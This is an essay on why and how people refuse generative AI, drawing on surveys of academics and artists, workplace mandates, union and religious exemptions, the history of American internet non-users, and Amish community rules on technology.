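Not all skilled professionals who don't use AI are deliberately refusing it. In a French study, *L'auto-efficacité numérique comme fondement d'un cadre d'usage des IA génératives*, Tali Otmani (2026) analysed questionnaires from 265 academics, whom she reached through professional networks between February 2024 and July 2025. She classed 95 as users (36%), 109 as cautious non-users (41%) who mostly cited lack of time, training or familiarity, and 61 as critical refusers (23%) who saw no value in the tools, distrusted them or opposed them on principle.

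Only 36% of the non-users were therefore refusers, even in a highly educated profession. That is well below the 59.5% of deliberate non-users in the Italian survey of the general public, though differences in sampling and classification could account for much of the gap. Still, the French figure is a reason not to assume that every professor who doesn't use a chatbot objects on principle, since many had simply not found the time.

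Tali Otmani also measured how confident the academics felt about using digital tools in teaching and assessment, and concluded that the refusers object because of their values, not because they lack ability. Her data mostly support this. Consistently low confidence was about as rare among refusers (3 of 61) as among users (5 of 95), and much more common among the cautious non-users (25 of 109). But only one refuser had consistently high confidence, compared with 18 users. The refusers seem ordinarily competent, neither frightened of computers nor especially keen on them. Some of the 61 were counted as refusers because they saw nothing of interest in AI, which need not involve much of an objection.

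### Mandates and dismissals

Academics and engineers can put off deciding whether to use AI until an employer asks them to, and some employers have insisted on it. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who did not follow his instruction to start using AI, according to HRD's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*. Microsoft considers AI use in performance reviews, Moneywise reports, citing an HR magazine.

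In the early days of generative AI, Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, got rid of about 80% of the staff. The title of Stoller (2026) gives the reason: *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance*. "Resistance" is management's description and can cover anything from open refusal to a lack of enthusiasm, so those dismissed had not necessarily all refused an order. ITPro's *Punishing workers for refusing to use AI is a terrible idea* reports that experts expect such punishments to wreck morale.

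The same vagueness affects a widely quoted survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. According to Fortune (2025), the survey found that one in three workers, and 41% of younger ones, had "actively sabotaged" their employer's AI plans. Sabotage here includes refusing to use the tools and avoiding training, so a copywriter who politely declines would count alongside one who turns out bad work on purpose. Writer also stands to gain if executives believe that reluctant staff are the obstacle, although its own strategy chief attributed much of the frustration to tools that don't work.

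Less formal pressure is probably more common than dismissal. One worker in the artists' survey said their boss had told employees they needed to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company. Departments that tried it as directed found it fine for some jobs and much worse for others, but the instruction remained in place. Another artist said AI use was so strongly encouraged that it felt mandatory. Nobody knows how many workers are in this position, because the evidence comes only from individual testimony and a few executives who publicized what they did.

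An employer's freedom to dismiss workers who decline AI also depends on the country. Michelle McKinnon, a Canadian employment lawyer, told HRD that she did not recommend the Coinbase approach in Canada, where an employer must either show serious misconduct or dismiss the person without cause.

### Contracts and religious exemptions

A few union contracts come close to giving workers a right to refuse AI. The strongest wording in a collection by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) is in the 2025–29 contract of LEO-GLAM, a union of library, archive and museum staff at the University of Michigan. It lets employees use their professional judgement to decide what use of AI is appropriate. An archivist who judges AI inappropriate for cataloguing letters can cite that wording.

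Most union contract clauses on AI are weaker. Postdoctoral researchers at Brown University won a promise that the university would tell their union about AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them. Technology staff at the New York Times struck for eight days and won a contract that sets up a committee on the effects of generative AI, which must meet twice a year if the union asks, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. At the New Republic, union members may use generative AI as a complementary tool but not as a primary one. This rule limits AI use but doesn't give individual journalists a right to avoid it.

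Employers want contracts that leave decisions about technology to management. They would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects, as lawyers explain in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Union clauses help only workers who have a union. Among the visual artists, 38% worked in an industry with organized labour, but 12% were union members. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), American workers without a union contract may be on their own because Congress has made little progress on AI at work.

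Some workers decline AI on religious grounds. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, asked her employer in April 2026 to exempt her from using AI, arguing that its ethical and environmental harms conflicted with her faith. The company agreed in May, Gizmodo reports, and Maus now writes and reviews her code by hand. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that the company's decision does not bind other employers.

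More employees are likely to ask to work without AI. Devjani Mishra, a lawyer for employers, says in *Popes Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) that clients already have employees asking to "carve their work away from AI". They can now cite an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, in which Pope Leo XIV warned about AI in May 2026. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026) note in *Flashpoints In Focus* that other Christian, Jewish and Muslim groups have also addressed the challenges of AI. American employers must generally accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) advise taking the requests seriously because a recent Supreme Court ruling made accommodations easier to win.

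The protection has two gaps. First, Maus's environmental objection closely resembles the one that 25 of the scientists gave, but a scientist who holds it on purely secular grounds would usually have no claim to an exemption. Second, as Segal, an employment lawyer, told HR Brew, "Accommodating doesn't mean accepting lower productivity standards." If colleagues who use AI finish twice as much work and the employer raises its targets to match, a programmer who works without AI can lose the job despite having an exemption.

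### Penalties for refusing and for using

Beyond the dismissals, there is little direct evidence that refusers earn less or have more trouble finding work. Some indirect evidence comes from a study by the software company Autodesk, cited by Moneywise, in which mentions of AI in design and manufacturing job listings rose by more than 56% in the period to April 2025. But a mention in a listing does not show that the employer turned anyone away for not using AI, or paid them less.

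The artists' own reports also do not show whether refusing AI hurts their income or job security. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income and 75% said it had made their job or client base less secure. But cheap AI images could do that to any illustrator, whether or not she uses AI. To find a penalty for refusing, one would have to compare refusers with similar artists who use AI, and this sample contains too few users for a convincing comparison.

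A penalty for using AI is better documented. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with about 4,400 participants. People who read descriptions of employees rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring exercise, managers who did not use AI were less inclined to pick candidates who did, while managers who were frequent users preferred them. The penalty also shrank when AI clearly suited the task. It will probably fade in many offices as more managers use AI, so people who refuse AI may not be able to count on their colleagues' disapproval of it for long.

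In illustration, the penalty for using AI is harsher and has less to do with laziness. A scientific illustrator in the artists' survey called being caught with AI art "a death sentence", because art directors blacklist offenders immediately. Blacklisting protects artists who refuse AI only if other people believe them. Some artists now record themselves drawing as proof in case someone accuses them of using AI, and Taylor and colleagues heard of artists changing their style for the same reason. Refusing AI therefore creates extra work even where clients approve of it.

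### When the employer controls the tools

Jiang and colleagues describe artists' non-use as an ongoing negotiation rather than a single choice. That seems to describe artists' daily practice better than their principles. The illustrator who left Midjourney over consent gives no sign of reconsidering that judgement, but artists must keep deciding how to handle clients' AI-generated sketches and software updates. One graphic designer has not updated Photoshop in a long time and keeps having to switch off new features in other programs. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's software, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work.

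Both are options for people who control their own computers. An employee whose company installs the software may not be able to refuse an update, and a freelancer who depends on one large client has little more choice. These workers can still refuse AI, but they usually need someone else's agreement, and their refusal tends to shrink to the part of the job they still control. Maus can write her own code by hand, but her colleagues can still use AI for theirs.

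A contract can require a workplace to discuss AI tools before turning them on. College staff in Spokane, Washington, left new AI features in their online teaching system switched off because their contract required such a discussion, according to the National Education Association (NEA), a teachers' union. No one had to refuse individually, and the features also stayed off for colleagues who had no objection to AI.

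## Americans who stayed off the internet

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know how long people who decline them will keep doing so, but the internet has a much longer record. In 2000 about half of American adults were offline, roughly the same share that now uses no chatbot. Most of the adults who were offline told pollsters that they did not expect to go online. Today almost every American adult uses the internet. Many of the people who had ruled it out later changed their minds, and about as many have died.

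### What non-users expected

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 48% of US adults were offline in 2000. The share was about 42% in 2002, 15% in both 2013 and 2015, and 7% in 2021, and it is now 3%. (Surveys from the same year can differ by a point or so. Pew also replaced telephone interviews with web and postal questionnaires in 2023, so the latest figures are slightly less comparable.)

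In 2000, 32% of people without internet access said they definitely would not get it, and another 25% said they probably would not (Lenhart, *Who's Not Online*, 2000). The combined share was almost the same in 2002, when 56% of non-users, or about 24% of all adults, said they would probably or definitely never go online (Pew Research Center, *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population*, 2003). In 2013, 92% of the adults still offline said they were not interested in using the internet or email (Pew Research Center, *Who's Not Online and Why*, 2013).

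The 56% figure measures what people expected to do and the 92% figure measures what they wanted, so the difference between them does not show that resistance hardened. When Pew asked non-users in 2002 whether they would like to go online, only 14% said yes, so the comparable change is a fall from 14% to 8%. Yet 40% of non-users in 2002 thought they would go online some day, which means at least a quarter of all non-users expected to end up using something they did not want.

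The expectations were a fairly good forecast for the first decade. About 27% of adults ruled out the internet in 2000, and the offline share stalled near that level, at 24 to 26%, from 2007 to 2010. It then fell to 17% by 2012 and kept falling, although in 2010 it would have been reasonable to think that everyone willing to go online had already done so.

### Conversion and cohort replacement

The share of Americans who are offline can fall without any non-user changing their mind. Suppose that every American who was offline in 2002 had stayed offline for life, while everyone who came of age later went online. At ordinary American death rates, a little under half of the 2002 non-users would have died by 2026, and the adult population has grown by about a quarter since 2002. Cohort replacement alone would therefore have lowered the offline share from 42% to about 18%, or about one percentage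 point a year.

The actual share is 3%, so the remaining 15 points must come from conversion, meaning people who were offline and later went online. This is a minimum, because some non-users went online before they died. (The calculation also ignores immigration and treats non-users as no more likely to die than other people of their age.)

The movement of non-users onto the internet is easiest to see among people who were middle-aged in 2000. That year, 39% of Americans aged 30 to 49 were offline. By 2021 most of that group were between 50 and 64, and Pew Research Center found only 4% of Americans in that age range offline. Perhaps a tenth of the group had died by then. Even if everyone who died had been a non-user, about two thirds of the group's original non-users must have gone online.

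The figures for older people are much weaker evidence of conversion, because they cover largely different people in each year. Pew Research Center's *7% of Americans don’t use the internet. Who are they?* reports that the share of people aged 65 and over who were offline fell from 86% in 2000 to 25% in 2021. Most people in the 2021 group had been between 44 and 64 in 2000, when about half of people that age were already online.

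The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happened to the people who said in 2002 that they would never go online. They were older than other non-users, with 71% over 50 and 41% over 65. The last column of the table applies approximate American survival rates to each age group.

| Age in 2002 | Per 100 who said they would never go online | Still alive in 2026 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
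| 18–29 | 6 | 6 |
| 30–50 | 23 | 20 |
| 51–65 | 30 | 18 |
| Over 65 | 41 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 47 |

The number of adults offline in 2026 equals about 4% of the 2002 adult population, or a sixth of the 24% who had ruled the internet out. Even if everyone offline today came from that group, they would account for at most 17 of the 47 survivors for every 100 people in it, so at least 30 must have gone online. The number of survivors is probably lower than 47, because non-users were poorer and more often disabled than other Americans. If it were 40, at least 23 would have gone online, still more than half.

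Most people who said they would "never" go online and lived another 24 years therefore did go online. About half of the original group died within those 24 years, and surveys of the whole population cannot show how many of them went online before they died.

### The same people over six years

Panel surveys can track individual changes because they interview the same people repeatedly. In *A Longitudinal Examination of Internet Diffusion and Adopter Categories*, Lunn and Suman (2008) analysed 453 Americans aged 12 and over who took part in all six rounds of a telephone survey between 2000 and 2006. About half (228) used the internet throughout, 74 never used it, 63 started after 2000 and continued, 30 stopped, and 58 used it on and off.

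Excluding the 88 people who stopped using the internet or came and went, 137 people were offline at the start, and 54% of them stayed offline for all six years. But some of those 88 had also begun offline. If all of them had, the share would be 33%. So between a third and just over half of non-users stayed offline for six years, and quite a few of the others tried the internet without becoming steady users.

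Lunn and Suman suggest that people often left the internet and came back because they paid for it by the month. Unlike someone buying a microwave oven, a subscriber decides again with every bill. People also left because they no longer had a computer, which was the most common answer when Pew asked people in 2002 why they had dropped offline.

The panel's most useful finding for judging refusal is that permanent non-users gave nearly the same reasons for being offline as later adopters had given just before they went online. In Lunn and Suman's comparison, both groups mostly mentioned cost or the lack of a computer, lack of interest, and not knowing how to use the internet. These answers would have been little help in predicting who was about to start.

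Age and work were better predictors of who stayed offline. People over 55 made up 18% of the earliest users, 48% of the latest adopters and nearly 75% of those who never went online. Of that last group, 72% had no job in 2000, many presumably because they had retired. Fewer than 10% had four years of college, compared with half of the earliest users.

The groups are small, with only 21 people among the latest adopters, so the survey could have missed a fairly large difference in their reasons. People who answer six rounds of a telephone survey also probably have more settled lives than average, so the panel may understate how often people moved on and off the internet. Neither limitation is evidence that people's reasons reliably predicted who would stay offline.

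### Why intentions did better in Hong Kong

A Hong Kong panel appears to contradict the American one. Researchers asked non-users by telephone whether they intended to adopt the internet, then interviewed them again later. *Predicting Internet Non-Users' Adoption Intention and Adoption Behavior* (2012) reports that people's behavior matched their stated intentions. Peng's doctoral thesis, *Intentional adoption, usage automaticity, and attitudinal dynamics*, used Hong Kong data from 2002 to 2005 and likewise found that earlier intentions were the main influence on whether non-users went online.

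However, Lunn and Suman looked at people's reasons for being offline, while the Hong Kong researchers looked at their plans. Plans reflect the obstacles people face and also what they know about their circumstances. Two retired women may both say they do not know how to use a computer, but if one has a grandson bringing her a laptop next month, their plans will differ. The Hong Kong study also found that non-users' attitudes to the internet did not match their later behaviour, which is consistent with the American study.

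Other people seem to have influenced these plans. Non-users who thought the internet was popular were more likely to intend to use it, and later to use it. *Behind the Digital Divide in Hong Kong*, from the public broadcaster RTHK, describes research in which the number of internet users in a person's home was the strongest predictor of use. People's confidence in their own ability also affected adoption, but having the time or equipment made no measurable difference.

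How well intentions predict adoption also depends on the interval. The Hong Kong data span three years, and American expectations also held up reasonably well over a few years. They failed over two decades, during which the internet changed a great deal. Intentions can also predict who will adopt first without predicting how many people eventually will. If most of those who say yes start within a year, and 10% of those who say no start each year after that, the survey predicts adoption well in the first year but badly by the tenth.

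When non-users of AI say they are "not at all likely" to use it in the next 12 months, their answer is therefore decent evidence of whether they will use it next year, but poor evidence of whether they will be using it in 2040.

### Who remained, and what "not interested" meant

As the offline population shrank, the people left in it differed more and more from the average adult. *Who Remains Offline and Why?* (Kappeler, Festic and Latzer, 2020) reports five representative surveys in Switzerland, where the share of non-users fell from 23% in 2011 to 8% in 2019. In 2019, the sample contained no non-users under 50, but 40% of people aged 70 and over and 39% of people on low incomes were offline.

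The share of Swiss non-users who wanted to go online fell from 28% in 2011 to 10% in 2019, but this need not mean that anyone became more opposed. Willing non-users went online, which left a higher share of unwilling people among those who remained. As a share of the whole population, non-users who did not express a wish to go online fell from about 17% to about 7%. The same process probably explains the 92% in Pew's 2013 survey.

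British and Swedish non-users changed in a similar way. In *The emergence of a "digital underclass" in Great Britain and Sweden*, Helsper and Reisdorf (2016) found that non-users were increasingly likely to be old, less educated, disabled or living alone. In Britain in 2013, the odds of being a non-user were 17 times higher for people with no qualifications than for those with higher education, after allowing for age and several other factors.

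Between 2009 and 2013, the share of non-users who called lack of interest their most important reason for staying offline rose from 62% to 71% in Britain and from 48% to 61% in Sweden. But when British non-users could give several reasons in 2013, 94% mentioned lack of interest, 76% lack of skills and around 70% lack of access. Most of those who said they were not interested would therefore also have had trouble going online if they had wanted to. There was a similar overlap among offline Americans in Pew's 2013 survey, where 92% were not interested and 63% said they would need help to start, so at least 55% fell into both groups.

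Interviews suggest that some people say they are not interested in the internet because that is easier than admitting they do not know how to use it or cannot afford it. For *Living Offline*, Reisdorf, Axelsson and Maurin Söderholm interviewed middle-aged non-users in Britain and Sweden, many of whom began by saying that the internet did not interest them much. Reisdorf recounts in the Benton Institute's *Decreasing numbers, increasing problems* that a few more questions brought out discomfort with technology, fear of breaking somebody else's equipment, and shame at being unable to use something so common.

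It is hard to know how far this applies to the typical non-user. The interviewees were between 25 and 55, so nearly everyone they knew would have been online. An 80-year-old whose friends are all offline has less reason to be embarrassed. Helsper and Reisdorf also doubt that embarrassment explains why lack of interest rose so much. If people were citing lack of interest instead of poor skills, mentions of poor skills should have fallen over the same period, but they did not.

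Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults* that non-use in later life now looks more like a choice than the result of barriers. They analysed 6,373 people aged 50 and over in England, most of them interviewed in 2022, and found little sign that the technology became physically harder to use with age. They also cite surveys in which 86% of offline adults in the UK said they were offline by choice, and 84% of those over 60 said nothing could persuade them to start.

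Those surveys rely on the same kind of answer that Reisdorf's interviewees took back when she pressed them. Knowles and colleagues also found that only cognitive ability, education and employment were robustly associated with the drop in internet use at older ages. This finding fits the idea of a free choice less well than they suggest, since people who find a device harder to learn have more reason to decide they don't need it. Both accounts are probably right about some people, and for many non-users, lack of interest and lack of skill are difficult to separate even in principle.

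Some non-users had clearly chosen to stay offline. In 2002 a fifth of American non-users lived in homes where somebody else went online, and interviewers for *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* found that a few of them were proud of not needing the internet and saw relying on it as a weakness. A suburban homemaker had a more practical objection: email would oblige her to keep in touch with more people. She joked that she and a friend who was also offline were "Dumb and Dumber", but by the time of the report the friend had gone online.

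### What moved people online

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the decline in non-use, but phones probably made a large difference for people put off by cost. In 2000, 39% of non-users said the internet was too expensive, and going online generally required a computer and a paid home connection. In 2026, 97% of American adults use the internet but only 78% have home broadband, so at least 19% get online some other way. Among people aged 65 and over, the gap is 18 points. Internet use in households with incomes under $30,000 (not adjusted for inflation) rose from 34% in 2000 to 91% in 2026, which would be hard to explain if people still needed to buy a computer to get online.

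Staying offline also became more inconvenient. Kappeler and colleagues write that the internet became the main way to file a Swiss tax return, so people who wanted a paper form had to ask for one, and that many companies began charging extra for paper invoices. People can give in to this pressure without becoming any more interested in the internet. The American non-users of 2002 who expected to go online without wanting to may have foreseen similar pressure.

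Changes in a person's own life had similar effects. The Centre for Ageing Better's *The digital age* (2018) notes that losing a job, falling ill or becoming a carer can change how much someone needs the internet. In *Digital inclusion in later life*, Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall (2018) followed people aged 50 and over in England for ten years. They found that frequent internet use in the oldest groups rose and then declined, and that poor health was a key factor in the decline. Some of the oldest people offline today may therefore be former users.

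Relatives helped people go online, but also made it unnecessary by using the internet for them. In 2013, 44% of offline Americans had asked a friend or family member to look something up or do something online for them. In Switzerland the figure was 40% in 2019, and the helpers were mostly children, grandchildren and partners. Swiss non-users who got this help were somewhat more likely to want to use the internet themselves, and Kappeler and colleagues think the exposure may encourage people to start. It is equally possible that people who were already curious asked for help more often.

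One American interviewed for Pew's 2003 report had little reason to start using the internet. He ran a business from home and preferred the telephone. His wife received and printed his emails, and his children did his searches, so he had most of the internet's benefits as long as his family was willing to help.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The age profile of Americans who use no chatbot today is remarkably close to that of Americans who were offline in 2000.

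| Age | Offline in 2000 | Never use a chatbot, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 30% | 34% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 54% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 86% | 77% |

Cohort replacement should therefore reduce chatbot non-use at a similarly slow pace, provided that nearly everyone coming of age adopts chatbots. Young Americans did adopt the internet, and the offline share of under-30s fell from 30% to 8% by 2009. Today's young Americans may do the same with chatbots, but their pessimism about AI makes this uncertain.

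Non-users could take up AI faster or slower than they took up the internet. Many chatbots have free versions that run on a phone or computer the non-user already owns, so someone who is merely uninterested can try one in a few minutes, which should speed adoption. But cheaper equipment brought many people online who could not afford the internet before, and it can bring few new users to AI because most people already have the equipment.

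Services also put less pressure on people to use AI deliberately than they did to use the internet. When a tax office moved its forms online, people had to use the internet or find somebody to do it for them. Embedded AI requires no such effort, so someone who never opens a chatbot may remain a non-user for life while dealing with AI every day.

The comparison is weakest for people who object to how companies build AI. Internet non-users mostly worried about what would happen to them online. In 2000, 54% thought the internet was dangerous, and others feared fraud, confusion or wasted time. Going online could ease many of those worries, but using an image generator would not resolve the artists' objection about consent. The internet non-users most like those artists are the few who were proud to stay offline in 2002, and Pew did not follow up to learn how many still were.

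## The Amish and refusal by community rule

The Amish are a Christian group, almost all in North America, who travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of many modern technologies. They have refused some technologies for more than a century. Their population has kept growing, while most of the Americans who individually ruled out the internet have since gone online or died. Each Amish congregation decides together what its members may own, and it can expel anyone who persistently breaks the rules.

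Most Amish are closer to limiters of technology than to non-users. They reject television, radio and personal computers but readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment, according to *Technology*, a page by Elizabethtown College's Young Center, which studies the Amish and related groups.

### How a church district decides

Elizabethtown College counts more than 40 Amish affiliations with differing practices, and final authority lies with the local church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Each district has an Ordnung, a set of rules on dress, technology and conduct that members almost always pass on by word of mouth.

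The Amish usually start using a new device before there is a rule about it. In WILL's radio report *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, explains that people try a technology first and leaders then judge whether it is acceptable. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes this judgment as mostly informal. Members discuss the technology, weigh custom against practical needs, and look at what neighbouring districts allow. They formally review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion. Changes have to be justified, but the review mostly reaffirms old customs, so a new device can spread for months or years before the church accepts it or asks its owners to give it up.

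Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, and Kraybill told the Associated Press (2014) that congregations, not bishops, have the final say. Bishops still have more influence than their single vote suggests, because they manage the agenda and can delay a decision or ignore a device that is gradually coming into use. Elizabethtown College's *Leadership* notes that bishops and other leaders are always men and normally serve for life.

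When a member breaks the rules, the ministers visit and ask them to "put away" the device, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*. If that fails, the bishop may excommunicate the member, whom the others then shun. Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline* explains that members may not accept rides or goods from a shunned person or sit with them at meals, though anyone who confesses and reforms can return. Shunning applies only to people who have been baptized, usually between 17 and 21, when they promise to obey the Ordnung.

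### Cars and electricity

Many Amish rules separate using a technology from owning it, a distinction outsiders often call hypocrisy. A man may hire a non-Amish driver but not buy a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric light but not install it at home. According to Nolt, the Amish object less to the car itself than to unrestricted use of it, which sends family members off in different directions. Someone who has to find and pay a driver makes fewer trips and depends on another person for each one.

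The usual ban on electricity from the public grid works in a similar way. In a house with sockets in every room, the owner can plug in a new appliance without first deciding whether it is worth having. Without the grid, a family must arrange power separately for each device: batteries for a clock, propane for a refrigerator, compressed air or hydraulic pressure for workshop tools.

Refusing grid electricity restricts the Amish less than it once did. Some Amish charge batteries from solar panels, and an inverter can turn battery power into the 110-volt current that ordinary American appliances need. But for the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, staying off the grid still symbolizes their separation from the wider world.

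Amish rules on technology are strictest around children. Most Amish schools have a clock, a stove, a hand pump for water and little else. Homes have more technology, and workshops have more than homes. A carpenter on a distant building site may use tools that his church would not allow in his own shop.

### The telephone since 1910

*Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) recounts how telephones spread quickly through Lancaster County, where promoters set up 14 companies between 1898 and 1912. Some Amish families joined party lines, on which neighbours could hear each other's calls. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account, in which two women gossiped about a third while she was listening on the line. The quarrel reached the church, and around 1910 its leaders decided that members would be better off without telephones.

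Some members would not give theirs up. The church split that year and lost a fifth of its members, although those who left attributed the split more to a dispute over shunning. They became the Beachy Amish, who have since adopted tractors, electricity and cars.

The Old Order Mennonites, a related group in the same county, faced the same dispute and compromised. In 1907 they banned telephones for clergy but not for other members, after a deacon pleaded with the bishop to avoid a split. Both groups thrive today, according to Umble, so a strict telephone ban was evidently not essential to survival.

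The Amish banned telephones in the home, but families soon put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes for necessary calls. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. Some Amish advertisements still gave the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 a.m., when the owner stood by the telephone. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) reported that Amish and Mennonite families in southern Maryland had built at least 12 hidden booths, one of them in a former chicken coop.

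Mobile phones were harder to fit into these arrangements. Amish builders took them up in the early 1990s because new housing sites had no landlines, and supporters argued that the phones were simply business telephones. After 2007, phones gained fast internet access, which most churches already banned. Because phones fit in a pocket, it was also harder for a church to tell who owned one than who had bought a car. Lancaster's bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones in 2007 but did not know who owned one, according to Peaceful Societies (2007).

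Some churches responded by changing the device. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a settlement where about 100 construction crews left for work each day. It adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone is too bulky to carry, cannot send texts or reach the internet, and belongs to the whole crew. Nolt found districts in three states where members had given up mobile phones for a similar cordless device.

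Ems repeatedly met church members who owned mobile phones despite a rule against them, and one minister had a Facebook account. She regards such exceptions as part of a continuing negotiation that respects Amish values. The religious historian David Weaver-Zercher is less convinced. In Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, he compares these members to a son who breaks his father's rules only when nobody is looking. He also cites the psychologist Charles Jantzi, who worries that social media will eventually undermine Amish life.

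It is too early to know who is right. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who sells offline computers to both groups, predicts "a big split" among the Lancaster Amish over smartphones. Such a split would have a clear precedent in 1910, and it could leave the stricter side smaller but more united.

### Why the group grows

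Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. Couples have five or more children on average, at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults, and few outsiders convert.

These figures are enough to explain the growth. If a couple has five children and 85% stay, about 4.25 people replace two, so the group roughly doubles in a generation. With families that large, the group would grow as long as a little over 40% of children stayed. At the American average of about 1.6 children, a group that won no converts would shrink even if every child stayed.

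Amish parents raise their children under the community's rules of refusal and ask them to commit to those rules before about age 22. So cohort replacement, which helped to shrink the offline population, favours refusal among the Amish.

The Young Center's Amish population figures count only groups that travel by horse and buggy and leave out car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that adopts cars drops out of the total, so the figures can't show how many Amish have given up the buggy, and they can make refusal look more durable than it is. They do show that the number of people who still refuse cars is growing, though this group makes up little more than 0.1% of the US population.

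### Amish users of AI

A few Amish people already use chatbots. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a copy of a New York Magazine article by Erik German, describes the Wengerd family of Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note, and his wife noticed it did not sound like him. His congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles and filtered internet access.

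Most of the use is for business. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, which Dupré based on the same article, lists emails, contracts and spreadsheets among the tasks. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His argument supports using the internet more than using AI, but the same kind of argument led to the adoption of mobile phones.

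Headlines exaggerate how common AI use is among the Amish. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of Holmes County's Amish are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is less than 5% overall, or under 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. This is one man's estimate, but even if the true figure were four times higher, use would be far below the American average.

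Existing rules about devices probably account for much of the gap, since a person without internet access has few ways to reach a chatbot. One way is by telephone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts how Lewis Wengerd, 21, called ChatGPT's number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine when he had no computer to hand. A smartphone ban does not prevent such calls, so a church that wanted to stop them would need a rule about AI itself. That rule would be even harder to enforce than the one on phones, since a finished letter or contract may show no sign that AI helped write it. Erik Wesner, who writes Amish America, expects AI to be the next technology the Amish have to decide how to handle.

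### What sustains the refusal, and what it costs

Shared rules make refusal easier for each member. Someone who is alone in giving up the telephone misses calls from everybody they know, but if the neighbours have none either, people go on visiting one another. With a shared rule, members also don't have to defend their refusal anew to every salesman, employer and teenage child.

Other Amish institutions reinforce the rules. Separate schools keep children away from most devices and teach them alongside other Amish children. Church members help one another after fires, illness and other misfortunes, so a family needs less outside insurance and has more to lose by leaving. Legal exemptions have helped too. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, the Amish are exempt from any military draft, from the requirement to attend school until age 16, and from Social Security, the federal pension system,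 which they neither pay into nor draw on. Nearly every Amish community has all of these supports, so the contribution of each is hard to judge.

Exemptions do not cover everything. Mille Lacs County in Minnesota moved its building permits to an electronic form during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some Amish people built homes without permits. Hallowell (2026) reports in *First Liberty* that the county later offered a paper form for an extra $50, and that one man went to jail over living in his home. This account comes from the lawyers for two Amish congregations.

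Membership has considerable drawbacks. Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, at about 14, which makes it harder to live outside the community later. Ems also lists limited medicine, strict gender roles and the devastating effects of shunning. One Ohio man told Richland Source that he left at 18 after church leaders refused to baptize him because he rode a bicycle. Some people presumably stay because they would lose their family and livelihood if they left, so high retention is not a simple measure of contentment.

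A community's authority over its members can also protect wrongdoers. In Holmes County, Amish women have accused leaders of covering up sexual abuse and domestic violence, according to ABC News' *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country* (2026). In neighbouring Wayne County, the sheriff's office arrested a bishop for allegedly failing to report suspected child abuse. Technology rules did not cause these cases, but a community that can make nearly everyone give up cars can also put heavy pressure on a victim to stay silent.

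Refusal also does not make the Amish self-sufficient. Amish America reported that Amish crews rebuilding homes after Hurricane Helene needed outsiders to drive them. Members of the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. If everyone in the area lived by the same rules, the Amish would have no drivers to hire and nobody to make their calls.

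### What AI non-users could copy

Harding reports in *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live ‘Like The Amish’* that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has suggested that much of humanity may choose to live away from the technological frontier, as the Amish do. The Amish example gives little support to a prediction on that scale. American adults who deliberately avoid chatbots far outnumber the Amish, but most of them have no common rules, schools or church, and many are just not interested in chatbots. They would have trouble agreeing on what to refuse, and even more trouble punishing anyone who used it anyway.

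They would also struggle to win similar exemptions. The Social Security exemption covers only religious groups that have existed since 1950 and provide for their own dependants. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court upheld the Amish right to end schooling early, but it stressed their long religious history and said a purely secular way of life would not have been enough. A new association of people who object to AI's energy use would fail both tests.

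Some occupations can reproduce part of the Amish system. Visual artists face convention bans and blacklists over AI art, which work as a rule with a real penalty. Unlike the Amish, illustrators have to recruit newcomers who grew up with AI, and much of the penalty depends on clients who could change their minds. Union contracts are more dependable while they are in force, but they cover only working hours.

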